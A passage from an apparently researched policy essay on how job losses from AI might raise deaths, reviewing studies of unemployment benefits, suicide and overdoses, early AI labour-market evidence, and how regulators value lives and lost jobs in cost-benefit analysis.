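Layoffs surely do not protect people in Massachusetts from suicide, so the last row shows the limits of assuming a straight-line relationship. The published coefficients have only two decimals, so the true figure in the third row could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Still, these estimates imply several times more deaths per lost job in a state with low benefits than in an average one.

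The second row also looks too large to describe laid-off workers alone. Americans of this age normally have a suicide risk of about 0.04 per 1,000 in a quarter, so an added 0.4 would make the risk more than ten times as high. By comparison, suicides roughly doubled after the Swedish plant closures. Hill and colleagues think the speed of the effect suggests that the people who died had been laid off or were very close to someone who had. If so, the estimate is probably too high. Otherwise, many of the deaths were among other people in the county, including some who lost jobs in layoffs too small to be counted.

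### Timing, and what it leaves open

The study's strongest evidence is an event study, which estimates the suicide rate separately for the quarter of a layoff and each of the three quarters before and after it. The rate rose only in the quarter immediately after the layoff, and the protective effect of benefits appeared in that quarter too. If a declining local economy were causing both the layoffs and the suicides, suicides should have started to rise before the layoff. *The Impact of Unemployment Benefits on the Mental Health of Underemployed Workers*, a study of underemployed Americans, fits this timing. It found that anxiety had fallen significantly six weeks after people received benefits, but not at two or four weeks.

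The timing is stronger evidence for a causal effect of layoffs than for a causal effect of benefits. The regression includes a constant for each state in each year, which accounts for anything that raises or lowers suicide across a whole state that year, but not for other reasons why layoffs do more harm in some states than in others. Massachusetts has a higher cap than Alabama, but it also has higher wages and more people with health insurance. If insurance softens the effect of a layoff, the regression attributes that difference to the cap. Hill and colleagues report no test that lets the effect of layoffs vary with other state policies.

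A result for lung cancer is more worrying. In the same regression, a mass layoff raises lung cancer deaths by an estimated 0.20 per 100,000 in the next quarter, and each $100 on the cap lowers them by 0.07. Both estimates are almost the same as those for suicide, and are also statistically significant. Hill and colleagues suggest that a layoff might hasten the death of someone already very ill, but an effect this large within three months is hard to believe. They also note that it may be a chance result among many tests. If chance or some hidden difference between states can produce the lung cancer result, it could have produced part of the suicide result. When they kept only large layoffs that did not overlap with others, the pattern for suicide was similar, but the intervals just included zero.

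Hill and colleagues also track effects for at most three quarters, so their design can't show what happens in later years. Displaced workers in Finland were still dying at higher rates decades after losing their jobs, mostly from causes other than suicide.

### Other American evidence

Cylus, Glymour and Avendano (2014, *Do Generous Unemployment Benefit Programs Reduce Suicide Rates?*) found that, between 1968 and 2008, each additional percentage point in a state's unemployment rate was associated with 0.16 more suicides per 100,000 people of working age, an increase of 0.8%. The increase was smaller where benefits were higher. They judged this effect of benefits small and doubted that raising benefits would be an efficient way to prevent suicide.

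The main estimate from Cylus and colleagues implies that benefits 10% above average remove about 30% of the effect of unemployment on suicide. But the estimate for everyone, −0.57, is more than twice the size of the separate estimates for men (−0.22) and women (−0.13), whose confidence intervals both include zero. An overall estimate should normally lie between the two, so differences between the sexes that the model did not remove have probably inflated it. Cylus and colleagues also found no clear protective effect when they modelled percentage changes in suicide instead of the number of deaths. Cancer deaths, which they used as a check, did not vary with benefits.

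Unemployment benefits could lower drug deaths by reducing financial stress, or raise them by giving people money to spend on drugs. In Wu and Evangelist (2022), *Unemployment Insurance and Opioid Overdose Mortality in the United States*, the first effect seems stronger. Between 1999 and 2012, layoffs had almost no relation to opioid deaths in counties with average benefits. In counties where the maximum total benefit was one standard deviation lower, about $8,800 instead of $12,410, each one-percentage-point rise in the mass layoff rate was associated with 6.5% more opioid deaths.

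Two checks by Wu and Evangelist make their result more convincing. Benefits did not change the effect of unemployment from causes other than mass layoffs, as one would expect, since few of those unemployed people received any. The result also held when they let the effect of layoffs vary with food assistance, Medicaid, tax credits and the minimum wage. However, the estimate fell by 40% when they allowed each state its own time trend.

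Hill and colleagues found a similar pattern for all drug overdoses in their simplest regressions, but the estimate shrank from −0.35 to −0.05 and was no longer statistically significant after they added demographic controls and a constant for each state in each year. Wu and Evangelist could not use those constants because their measure of benefits varied only by state and year. They also used yearly data and a two-year layoff rate, which could pick up slower effects. HealthDay's *Reduction in Drug-Related Overdoses Associated With Unemployment Insurance* (2024) describes a newer study by Silvia Martins and colleagues, which again linked more generous benefits to fewer overdose deaths from 2014 to 2020. The evidence on overdoses is mixed.

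It is also unclear whether paying benefits for longer helps. Wu and Evangelist found that emergency extensions beyond the usual 26 weeks added almost nothing. Hill and colleagues found fewer suicides after layoffs where extensions were longer, but in their fullest model the result was significant only at the 10% level.

Other ways of raising low incomes seem to reduce suicide too. Godøy, Dow and colleagues compared American states from 1999 to 2015 in *How economic policy can be targeted to reduce suicide*. Among adults without a college degree, a 10% higher minimum wage was associated with 3.6% fewer suicides, and a 10% larger earned income tax credit, which tops up low wages, with 5.5% fewer. Both estimates were lower in the paper as later published. Neither policy affected suicides among graduates, who rarely benefit from them, which makes a causal effect more plausible. Neither policy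 affected drug deaths.

These results are weak evidence about people who have lost their jobs, because both policies raise the incomes only of people who work. They may be more relevant to displaced workers who find a new job at lower pay. A study by John Kaufman and colleagues, reported in Neuroscience News' *$1 increase in minimum wage linked to 3.5%*, suggests that a higher minimum wage protects less-educated adults more when unemployment is high. In the American robot study, deaths also rose less in states with more generous safety nets.

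### Europe and Canada

In Kaya Ay's panel, benefits seemed to protect people from suicide even though unemployment itself had no significant effect. According to Cylus and colleagues, another comparison between countries, by Stuckler's team, found no sign that spending on cash benefits weakened the link between unemployment and suicide in Europe. Spending is a poor measure of how generous benefits are, though, since it rises whenever more people are out of work. A review of published research, *Can Government Responses to Unemployment Reduce the Impact of Unemployment on Suicide?*, found only five studies of benefits, three of which linked them to fewer suicides. The effects were small and mainly among men.

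Help finding work may matter as well as cash benefits. *The Impact of Economic Recessions on Depression, Anxiety, and Trauma-Related Disorders* describes a study by Reeves and colleagues of 24 European countries, in which each additional percentage point of male unemployment was associated with 0.94% more suicides among men. Each extra $10 (presumably per person) spent on programmes such as training and job placement reduced that to about 0.91%. At that rate, a country would have to spend about $360 more to cancel the effect.

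Finland, Sweden and Denmark pay higher unemployment benefits than the United States, yet displaced workers there still died sooner than their peers. The early rise in displaced Swedish men's risk of death was close to the bottom of the range found in Pennsylvania. Generous benefits have therefore not been enough to prevent these deaths. They may still have prevented others, because the studies cannot show how many workers would have died without them. Lost family resources explained only a minority of the added deaths among Finnish men, so replacing more of their income would probably have prevented only some of those deaths.

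Studies that test benefits more directly, several of them cited by Hill and colleagues, also give mixed results. Ahammer and Packham found that a nine-week extension of benefits in Austria reduced women's prescriptions for opioids and antidepressants but had no significant effect on mortality. Mortality was not the study's focus, and there may have been too few deaths to detect a modest effect. Voßemer and colleagues compared 26 countries and found that more generous benefits softened the effect of unemployment on well-being but not on health. Even within the Netherlands, one study found a 34% higher risk of death in the two years after a firm closed, while another found more evidence that health improved shortly after an unexpected job loss.

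In Canada, unemployed people who received benefits had lower mortality than those who did not. This is weak evidence that benefits reduce mortality, because people usually need a steady work record to qualify, and those with one tend to be healthier already. *The Health Effects of US Unemployment Insurance Policy* illustrates the problem. American states with higher benefits had less cardiovascular disease among people over 50, but changes in a state's benefits were not significantly associated with the disease.

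The evidence that benefits help is reasonably good for suicide, mixed for overdoses and close to absent for heart disease and cancer. Suicide accounts for only a small share of the added deaths among displaced workers, so most of those deaths might still occur even if benefits prevented every added suicide.

### Which benefits to assume

Suppose again that AI displaces 1.5 million Americans in a year. On Hill's estimates, about 630 more people would die by suicide in the quarter after the layoffs if every state had Alabama's 2010 cap, but only about 100 if every state had the average cap. The numbers are rough, but the technology and the layoffs are the same in both cases. A fixed price per lost job based on data from low-benefit states would attribute all 630 deaths to AI, although the average cap could have prevented about 530 of them.

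Both the layoffs and the low cap contribute to those 530 deaths, so no calculation can assign them wholly to one or the other. Policymakers can estimate the deaths under current benefits and under more generous ones, then add the cost of the more generous benefits. They could then see whether slowing the use of AI or supporting the people it displaces would prevent the same deaths for less money. They should count the lower toll only if the government is actually going to pay for the more generous benefits.

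Hill and colleagues estimate that, in an average county, paying 4,700 claimants an extra $100 a week for 13 weeks costs $6.1 million a year and prevents 1.06 suicides, or about $5.8 million per suicide prevented. That is below the roughly $7 million they use as the value of a statistical life. But a higher cap would also raise payments to people who lost their jobs outside mass layoffs. Based on Wu and Evangelist's figures, including them would raise the cost to between $8 million and $10 million. On the other hand, many claimants earn too little to reach the cap and would get nothing extra, and the money helps the people who receive it in other ways.

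An assessment also has to state how long benefits last and who gets them. Fewer than 30% of unemployed Americans received unemployment insurance in 2019, so a higher cap would not have directly helped the rest. Applying the Finnish increase in mortality to American workers means assuming Finnish benefits and health care, and applying the Pennsylvania increase means assuming the American safety net of the 1980s.

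## How job loss from AI may differ from earlier job loss

The estimates of deaths per lost job come from recessions, closed factories, and places where robots or Chinese imports replaced workers. AI may take different jobs, from different people, while the economy as a whole is growing. Each of these differences could raise or lower the number of deaths.

### Jobs and AI in late 2026

So far the clearest losses are among young workers, and they seem to come mostly from reduced hiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. After generative AI came into wide use, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger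 and Hosseini, 2025) studied 285,000 American firms and found that those adopting AI employed fewer junior staff, mainly because they hired fewer rather than dismissed more.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to official pay records, and ruled out average changes in earnings or hours of more than a percent or two. The Danish and American results can both be true, since a shortage of junior jobs barely changes an average across all ages. But the data in all three studies end by 2025, and AI systems have become much more capable since then.

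Economists worry mostly about future job losses from AI. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence open letter organised by Stanford University's digital economy lab. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that they warned of "large-scale job displacement" over the next ten years but also raised the possibility of "major gains in living standards". They did not estimate how many jobs might be lost.

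Call centres are an early test, because chatbots do much of the same work. According to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*, major American companies have cut thousands of support jobs at home, while employment in Philippine call centres nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million. Some of the American jobs may have moved abroad instead of being replaced by AI. Most of that period came before chatbots were in wide use, so the Philippine growth is weak evidence about their effect.

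Most of these changes could happen without showing up as unemployment. A graduate who cannot find a first job may stay at university or move back in with parents, and the unemployment rate counts neither. *Reconceptualising labour utilisation and underutilisation* reports that around 20% of inactive working-age people say they want a job. Layoff counts also miss some job losses. HCAMag's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026) describes how Commonwealth Bank of Australia wound back an offshore contract after an AI rollout. Hundreds of contractors lost their jobs, but the bank's own books showed no formal layoff process.

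Past recessions also had hiring freezes and people who gave up looking for work, so the usual coefficient for deaths per point of unemployment already includes some of the resulting harm. But if AI leads employers to shrink mainly by not hiring, each point of unemployment will correspond to more missing jobs than in the past, and the coefficient will underestimate deaths.

No published study has measured that mix for AI, but one forecast gives a sense of it. gerarddevalence's *Recent Research on AI Effects on Employment and Work* cites a forecast that unemployment will rise by half a percentage point, or about 850,000 people, while displaced workers look for new jobs. The same researchers estimate that 2.5% of American jobs, roughly 4 million, would be at risk if current uses of AI spread across the economy.

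The two figures imply extra deaths over different periods. If each percentage point of unemployment raised suicides by 1%, the half-point rise would add about 245 suicides a year for as long as it lasted. If instead 4 million people were displaced, and their risk of suicide rose by the 38% that Maczulskij found in Finland, about 300 more people would die by suicide each year for a decade, long after the unemployment rate had recovered.

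### Income and time out of work

Lost income would probably matter more if AI lowers the value of a person's skills. The Pennsylvania men who lost the most pay had to leave a declining industry, and they also had the largest increases in mortality. If AI can also do the office or sales job that a displaced call-centre worker takes next, the worker may have to change jobs again.

Unemployment benefits also replace a smaller share of high salaries. Under the most generous state cap in Hill's data, an American who earned $2,000 a week would have received at most $721, or 36% of the old wage, while a lower-paid worker would get about half. Many professionals have savings or a partner who earns well, which makes up for some of the lost income for a while.

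Governments might, however, find it easier to help people who lose jobs to AI than those who lose them in a recession. In a recession, tax receipts fall just as more people claim benefits. If AI raises output while it displaces workers, receipts could rise along with claims, provided the government can tax the profits. Lost income is therefore the cause of added deaths that policy can most easily address, although lost family resources explained only a minority of the added deaths in Finland.

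AI would probably also keep some people unemployed for longer. After a recession, employers usually start hiring again for the same kinds of work, and in April 2020 most unemployed Americans expected to be called back to the same job. A translator whose clients now use software has no similar recall to expect. Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026), in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a Google DeepMind review of research on people without paid work, conclude that unemployment does more harm to mental health and life satisfaction the longer it lasts.

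How easily people find new work depends partly on how quickly jobs disappear. If an occupation shrinks over twenty years, much of the decline can come from retirement, as it did in Sweden, and few people face a long search. But if employers replace a whole department in one year, the workers who are laid off will all be looking for the same scarce jobs.

### Role, status and stigma

People who lose a job lose their pay, but also a structure for the day, company and a recognised place among others. *Artificial Intelligence, Job Loss, and the Psychiatric Significance of Work* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), a commentary for clinicians, argues that a universal basic income would meet only one of the many needs that work meets, and that widespread worklessness would therefore bring very high rates of depression and anxiety. This is an opinion, but it has some support. Chan and colleagues report that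 unemployment does harm beyond the effect of lower income, and that most lottery winners keep working even after large wins.

But Chan and colleagues also describe many people who do well without a job. Retirees generally report high wellbeing if they chose to retire. Unemployed people can become more satisfied when they reach retirement age, when they are no longer expected to work but their income and daily routine have not changed. This suggests that much of the harm of unemployment comes from failing to meet an expectation rather than from not working.

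The expectation that people work could weaken if enough people could no longer meet it. Chan and colleagues doubt that this would happen quickly, especially if AI displaces people in only some occupations. In one American poll they cite, 67% of respondents thought people need jobs to have purpose and dignity.

In *Misery Needs Company*, Lee and Pescosolido (2024) tested whether unemployment is less dangerous where it is common. They combined a federal register of violent deaths, including suicides, with census survey data on the living population. Their data covered 37 states for 2016 and 2017, and 16 states for 2005 to 2017. In the larger sample, 32.9 of every 100,000 unemployed people died by suicide each year, compared with 19.1 of every 100,000 employed people. The ratio of 1.72 is almost the same as the 1.70 in Milner's pooled studies.

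The gap in suicide rates between unemployed and employed people was smaller where unemployment was higher. In counties with an unemployment rate one standard deviation above average, the suicide rate among unemployed people was lower by 20.7 per 100,000, which is more than the whole gap. The gap also narrowed over time, and a six-point rise in national unemployment was associated with 14 fewer suicides per 100,000 unemployed people. Their suicide rate jumped in 2008, before unemployment peaked, and reached its lowest point in 2013, at 25.5 per 100,000.

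Lee and Pescosolido call this the "sameness" effect. Unemployed people can blame the economy and find company when many others are out of work, but are more likely to feel that they have failed when few others are. The pattern held in comparisons of the same local labour markets over time, and after allowing for education, physical health and extended unemployment benefits.

Lee and Pescosolido do not call the effect causal, and selection could produce the same pattern. The unemployed are healthier on average in a slump, so their suicide rate would fall even if job loss harmed each person as much as before. Martikainen and Valkonen's Finnish results also suggest selection, and Lee and Pescosolido could not rule it out because they had no measure of mental illness.

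Death certificates may also misclassify people's employment status. Lee and Pescosolido inferred each person's status from the entries for current and usual occupation. If the certificate for a recently laid-off electrician reads "electrician", that death counts among the employed. In a recession, the number of unemployed people would then grow faster than the number of recorded suicides among them, and their suicide rate would appear to fall. The recorded rate for people outside the labour force is only 7.5 per 100,000, which seems low for a group that includes many disabled and elderly people and suggests that such errors are common.

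If the sameness effect is real, mass displacement would be less dangerous for each unemployed person but could still add deaths, because more people would be unemployed. With 4% of about 170 million American workers unemployed, a gap of 13.8 suicides per 100,000 comes to about 940 suicides a year. At 10% unemployment and half the gap, it comes to about 1,170. To keep the number from rising, the gap would have to shrink by 60% at 10% unemployment and by 80% at 20%. Extending the national trend that far gives a suicide rate below zero for the unemployed, so the trend can't stay linear up to that point.

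Stigma may be worse if AI takes over only a few occupations while the rest of the economy does well, because displaced workers will be surrounded by people who still have jobs. Lee and Pescosolido suggest that people who lose jobs to automation may feel that they fell behind the technology, and so blame themselves. They could also blame themselves less, since everyone can see that the machine is an outside cause. Nobody has tested which reaction is more common among people who have lost work to AI.

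### Fear, and the people still in work

Fear of losing a job can spread much faster than job loss, so AI may well affect mortality through fear first. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) cites a 2024 American Psychological Association report in which 41% of American workers, and 50% of younger workers, worried that AI would make their jobs obsolete.

Applying a published risk for job insecurity to all of these people would be a mistake. If the pooled relative risk of 1.64, which is based on low-certainty evidence, applied to 41% of American workers, fear of AI would cause about a fifth of suicides among American workers, or some 6,000 a year. A new cause of that size should be visible in the national total, but the total stayed at around 49,000 a year from 2022 to 2024. Either the worry people report in surveys about AI is much milder than the insecurity in those studies,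 or much of the association is not causal.

Direct studies of the wellbeing of workers exposed to AI have found mixed and mostly small effects. In *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers*, Giuntella, Konig and Stella (2025) followed German workers from 2000 to 2020 and compared those in occupations more and less exposed to AI. The two groups had been on similar paths before AI became widely available. Afterwards, Giuntella and colleagues found no sizeable harm to wellbeing or mental health, and some improvement in physical health, perhaps because the work became less strenuous. Their study has the strongest design of the group, but its data end two years before ChatGPT appeared.

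Bather, Cuevas and colleagues (2026), in *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress*, used a US Census Bureau survey from March 2026 that asked 6,238 employed adults which of eleven kinds of task they had used AI for at work. About 52% had used it for at least one. Using AI for one standard deviation more kinds of task was associated with life satisfaction 0.11 standard deviations higher (interval 0.06 to 0.16) and a 13% higher prevalence of loneliness (interval 2% to 25%). Moderate to severe distress was about equally common among users (7.7%) and non-users (7.3%).

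These results come from a single point in time, so they may arise because contented workers use AI more. Users were also much better off, with 42% living in households with incomes of at least $150,000, compared with 17% of non-users. The life satisfaction result held after Bather and colleagues adjusted for income and occupation, but the loneliness result became significant only after they adjusted for income and education. The sample included only people with jobs, so it missed anyone who was out of work because of AI.

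*Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, a study of more than 8,000 employees in 27 European countries, found slightly lower financial security and life satisfaction among workers with more exposure to AI. The data did not support the researchers' hypothesis that exposure reduces wellbeing by making workers feel threatened. Their measure of exposure includes software that allocates tasks and tracks staff, so the result may have more to do with being monitored than with being replaced.

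The most negative finding comes from a study of 137 countries by Zhao and colleagues, described in *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026). Countries with higher AI adoption had lower current and expected wellbeing, and Zhao's team suggest this is because of anxiety about jobs, income and privacy. But these countries also differ from others in many ways, and the comparison can't show that the anxious people were the ones exposed to AI.

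These studies are evidence against the idea that working alongside AI has already caused widespread distress, but none of them measured deaths or followed people who had lost a job to AI.

### When jobs disappear and output grows

Recessions reduce total deaths partly because factories and traffic slow down, which makes the air cleaner. AI could remove jobs without slowing either. An insurance company that replaces its claims staff with software doesn't pollute less, and if AI makes the whole economy grow, factories, lorries and power stations will be busier.

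Finkelstein's estimate is that deaths fall by 0.5% for each point of unemployment, so a one-point rise in an ordinary recession means about 15,500 fewer American deaths a year. Cleaner air explains at least a fifth of that reduction and possibly all of it. If AI raised unemployment by one point while output and pollution held steady, the reduction could be anywhere from about 12,400 deaths a year to none. If output and pollution grew, deaths could increase even before counting any harm to the people who lost their jobs. Office workers who no longer commute would drive less, but road accidents account for only about 7% of the deaths that a recession prevents.

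A growing economy can pay for better health care and support, and Cutler's team found that people who were young during a boom had lower mortality as adults. Job loss in a growing economy would lack the short-run benefit of a recession, but it might also avoid some of the long-run damage.

### Office workers, women and the young

Most of the evidence on job displacement and death comes from men in industrial jobs, but AI seems more likely to affect office workers. In Bather's survey, 31% of the workers who used AI had a graduate degree, compared with 9% of non-users. Using AI is different from losing a job to it, but the survey gives some idea of where employers could next replace workers with AI.

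There is very little evidence on how job loss affects graduates' mortality. Better-educated people usually have lower death rates, so the same relative increase in risk would add fewer deaths among them. They may also have more savings and contacts. But someone who spent years training for a profession may lose more status when it declines, and no study of plant closures shows how much that matters.

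Job loss from AI may affect many women, because they hold many clerical and customer service jobs. Studies of plant closures mostly found that women who lost their jobs did not die sooner, but women in the shrinking Swedish occupations that Hernnäs studied were more likely to die from alcohol, drugs or suicide. Applying the Finnish or Pennsylvania estimate for men to a mostly female workforce could therefore overstate the deaths, as the plant closure studies suggest, or miss their main causes, as the Swedish study suggests.

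Hiring has already slowed for young people. Taylor (2003) found that among men in 20 countries from 1975, suicide rates followed unemployment at younger ages but were largely unrelated to it at older ages, except in Japan and the United States. Kim and Cho found no significant link at ages 25 to 34, so the age pattern is uncertain. Because few people die at these ages, even a large relative increase in risk adds few deaths. About 1.5 in 1,000 Americans aged 25 to 34 die each year, and Sullivan and von Wachter's 17% increase would add about 0.25 per 1,000, a third of what it adds at the average working-age death rate. Each of those deaths would take away many more years of life than a death at an older age.

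Displacement studies cover only people who had a job to lose, so they don't measure the effects on people who never get a first job. This is a serious gap if AI mainly keeps new workers from entering an occupation. Studies of long-term unemployment are a closer match, but they have the selection problems described earlier.

### A tipping point, or more jobs

The channels so far concern what happens to each person who loses work. The total also depends on how many people that is, and on whether one round of job losses leads to another. Occhipinti, Hynes and colleagues (2024), in *In the Shadow of Smith's Invisible Hand*, argue that AI could push an economy past a threshold beyond which job losses feed on themselves. They built a model of the Australian economy up to 2050, which works like this:

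1. Firms invest in AI, so the amount of capital per worker grows faster than its past average of 1.8% a year.
2. As capital per worker grows, more people become unemployed or underemployed, meaning that they have fewer hours than they want.
3. Total income falls, because fewer people earn a full wage and competition for jobs holds wages down.
4. Productivity rises, which lowers the price of some goods but not of housing, education or insurance.

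The outcome is an index of what the average person can buy:

C = Y / (w·p + 1 − w)

Here Y is disposable income per person, p is the price of the goods that AI makes cheaper, as a fraction of their starting price, and w is the share of income spent on them. If income fell by 26%, and prices fell by a fifth on half of what people buy, the index would be 0.74 / 0.9 = 0.82, a fall of 18%. The team ran the model 200 times for each of three rates of investment, varying the assumptions. The table gives the median change by mid-2050, compared with a future in which capital per worker keeps growing at 1.8%.

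| Growth in capital per worker | Unemployed and underemployed | Disposable income per person | What people can buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | +37% | −13% | −8% |
| 7% a year | +98% | −26% | −21% |
| 10% a year | +137% | −32% | −28% |

Faster job creation prevents a decline in purchasing power if AI investment is modest. With investment at 7% a year, even six times the normal rate of job creation only delays the decline, so people can buy more at first and then less. In a still faster case, where AI replaces about a quarter of current work, Occhipinti and colleagues estimate that job creation would have to rise 10.8-fold to keep purchasing power from falling over twenty years.

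The abstract of the published version, *Generative AI may create a socioeconomic tipping point through labour displacement* (2025), is easy to misread because it describes the 7% case as doubling the number of underused workers from "its current level". The doubling is relative to the 2050 baseline, which is nearly twice the 2023 figure of 1.4 million, so the 7% case means about 5.5 million people. The abstract also gives the 10.8-fold figure without explaining that, in the preprint, it belongs to the faster case.

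Occhipinti and colleagues' results depend on assumptions that make decline more likely. They assumed the shape of the curve relating capital per worker to underemployment, because nobody has data on AI at this scale. They also assumed no government action. In their model, productivity raises living standards only by lowering prices, not by raising wages or profits that could be spent or taxed. Even without extra AI, income per person in the model falls until 2050, which would be a sharp break with Australia's past.

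The model also leaves out the vicious circle that the argument is about. AI investment and job creation affect what people can buy, but a drop in what people buy does not reduce hiring. The model can therefore show people getting poorer than they would otherwise have been, but not a self-reinforcing recession. Occhipinti and colleagues say they aim to show that a threshold is plausible, and they call for further work on feedback loops. It is reasonable to treat the threshold as a hypothesis and the figures as illustrations.

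According to *Artificial intelligence, recessionary pressures and population health*, people shut out of good work face a higher risk of deaths of despair, and a weaker economy leaves governments with less to invest in health and social care. Reduced public investment would also harm people who never lost a job, and a cost estimated per displaced worker would leave out that harm.

Some economists expect AI to create work because when a service gets cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that the industry needs more workers. They call this the Jevons paradox. In May 2026, economists told Fortune (2026) that it explained why overseas call centres were still growing. Earlier research had found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised exports by 17.5%, and Emma Harrington of the University of Virginia suggested that AI now lets firms trade labour across languages in the same way.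 Others think call centres survive because AI is not yet good enough to replace their workers, which could change within a year or two.

The two sides disagree mainly about where the gains go. Extra output is always someone's income, so total spending need not fall when machines do more of the work. Spending will fall if the income goes to people who save most of it and governments do not redistribute it. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to take over or heavily assist only about 5% of jobs within ten years. If he is right, neither a collapse nor an enormous boom is likely soon.

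New jobs would not cancel the harm to the people who lost the old ones. An office clerk in Ohio gains nothing from a call-centre job in Manila, and a displaced worker of 55 may not be able to take a new job in the same town. Higher average incomes would help displaced workers only if some of the money reached them, and even then might not lengthen their lives, since Swedish lottery winners did not live longer after their windfalls. An economy could therefore end up with more jobs and still have additional deaths among displaced workers, so it matters whether an analyst counts job losses gross or net.

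Occhipinti's model leaves out deaths from job loss, because unemployed people in it die at the ordinary rate for their age. Rates from the displacement studies give a rough sense of how many deaths that omits. In the 7% case, 2.8 million more Australians are unemployed or underemployed in 2050. At the 0.35 to 1.2 added deaths per 1,000 displaced workers found in Finland and Pennsylvania, that would mean about 1,000 to 3,300 deaths a year. Brenner's later figure of 31 per 1,000 would give about 85,000.

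## Turning deaths into money in a policy assessment

Governments compare a policy's good and bad effects by expressing as many of them as possible in money. To include deaths from AI job loss, an analyst needs a monetary value for each death and an estimate of the number of deaths. American agencies have published the value, so the main difficulty is estimating the number.

### The value of a statistical life

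The US Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA, explains the idea with an imaginary survey. Researchers ask 100,000 people what each would pay to lower their own risk of dying next year by 1 in 100,000. If the average answer is $100, the group would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is that total:

VSL = payment per person / reduction in each person's risk

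The value of a statistical life is a price for small changes in the risk of death. EPA stresses that it does not measure what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. Economists estimate it partly from the extra pay people accept for dangerous work.

*HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) reports that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) now values a statistical life at $14.1 million, with a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million. HHS started from a review of research that put the midpoint at $9.0 million in 2013, and raised it by about 55% for inflation and growth in real incomes. The round $10 million used in the calculations so far is about 30% below HHS's value. EPA has used roughly $11.7 million, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026).

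HHS assumes that the value of a statistical life (VSL) grows in proportion to earnings, reaching $15.6 million by 2035. Under this method, the value assigned to each death would be lower if AI reduced average earnings and higher if AI raised them. HHS applies one average VSL to the whole population, so it does not assign a lower value to the life of a worker who has lost their salary.

### Lives or years of life

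A single VSL treats the death of a 45-year-old and the death of an 80-year-old as equal losses. The alternative is to price each year of life. HHS calculates that price from the VSL of a 40-year-old, who has on average 40.7 years left:

value of a life-year = VSL / discounted years remaining

Discounting gives a year of life far in the future less weight than one now. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 40.7 years count as 23.1, so a year is worth $14.1 million / 23.1, or $611,000. At 7%, they count as 13.7, and a year is worth $1.03 million.

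The choice matters here because people who lose jobs are mostly of working age, while most of the people who live longer in recessions are old. If a displaced worker dies at 45 instead of living 36 more years, the death costs $13.3 million at the 3% discount rate. Preventing the death of an older person with ten years left is worth $5.2 million.

In the earlier example, a recession displaces 20,000 long-serving workers in a region of a million people. In the first year, about 60 more of those workers die than otherwise would, and 136 fewer people over 65 die. At $14.1 million per death, the recession has a net benefit of about $1.1 billion across these two groups. Valuing the same changes in deaths by life-years gives a net cost of about $90 million at a 3% discount rate and a net benefit of about $180 million at 7%.

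Counting years of life lost fits the common view that dying young is worse, but it also puts a lower value on protecting old people, which many find offensive. In 2003, EPA stopped using a lower value for people over 70 after protests against what critics called a senior death discount. Neither counting years nor counting deaths is plainly right, and the net effect can be a cost under one and a benefit under the other, so an assessor who weighs deaths among displaced workers against lives saved in a slump should show both results.

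### How governments treat a lost job

Textbook cost-benefit analysis hardly counts a lost job as a loss, because it assumes that laid-off workers soon find other jobs. A layoff then has a negative cost, since it frees labour for other uses.

Executive Order 12866 directs American agencies to consider harm to employment when they write major rules. In practice, they usually report job effects next to the cost-benefit calculation without pricing them. The British Treasury takes a similar approach in the Green Book, its manual for appraising public spending. Appraisers generally may not count an effect on total national employment, and when they claim new jobs for one town, they have to subtract those drawn from elsewhere. The 2022 Green Book priced a year in good health at £70,000, while HHS now uses $726,000, so the same deaths would be valued several times lower in a British assessment.

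In *Regulation, Unemployment, and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the American law professors Masur and Posner argued that agencies should predict how much unemployment a rule will cause, put a price on it and include it with the other costs. They thought the price could exceed $100,000 per worker.

Haveman and Weimer (2015), in *Public Policy Induced Changes in Employment*, examined the price Masur and Posner put on a lost job. For a worker paid $50,000, Masur and Posner estimated a direct cost of $100,000 and added up to $160,000 for costs to other people, for a total of up to $260,000. Haveman and Weimer warned that at such a price fewer environmental rules would probably pass a cost-benefit test, and very expensive schemes to prevent dismissals would look worthwhile.

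Their own estimate was about 73% of a year's pay, at a time when unemployment is around 10%. Most of it comes from a short sum. A dismissed worker is out of work for 0.6 years, then earns 3% less for six years:

0.6 + 0.03 × 6 = 0.78 years of pay

Discounting barely changes this. Adding the cost of searching for work and subtracting the value of the worker's free time brings it to 73%.

The most important question is how large the pay cut is and how long it lasts. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter followed long-serving workers after mass layoffs and estimated that they lost 1.4 years of earnings when national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years when it was above 8%. Haveman and Weimer consider these estimates too high for most job losses, because mass layoffs leave many people looking for work in the same local labour market at once, and because long-serving workers make up only 20%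 to 25% of people who lose jobs. They also question whether the pay cut lasts for the twenty years that Davis and von Wachter assume.

Their objections also apply to deaths, since nearly all the good estimates of mortality after job loss come from the same kind of event and the same kind of worker. For AI, however, the 3% pay cut may be too low an estimate. It is an average for American workers who found new jobs between 2009 and 2011, many in their old line of work. Workers whose skills AI has made less valuable may fare worse. Haveman and Weimer also assume that a policy moves too few workers to affect wages, which is reasonable for a rule on paint fumes but not for a forecast of 20% unemployment.

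The Center for Progressive Reform generally defends regulation, but its *Accounting for Job Loss*, a response to a critic of regulation, accepts that analysts should in principle include the special harms of job loss. It adds that they should do so for every policy. By that standard, an agency that prices lost jobs when it considers AI would also have to price them in trade deals and budget cuts.

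No government appears to have published an AI impact assessment that estimates the number of deaths from job loss. The nearest precedent comes from American disputes over workplace safety more than thirty years ago.

### When officials counted deaths from lost income

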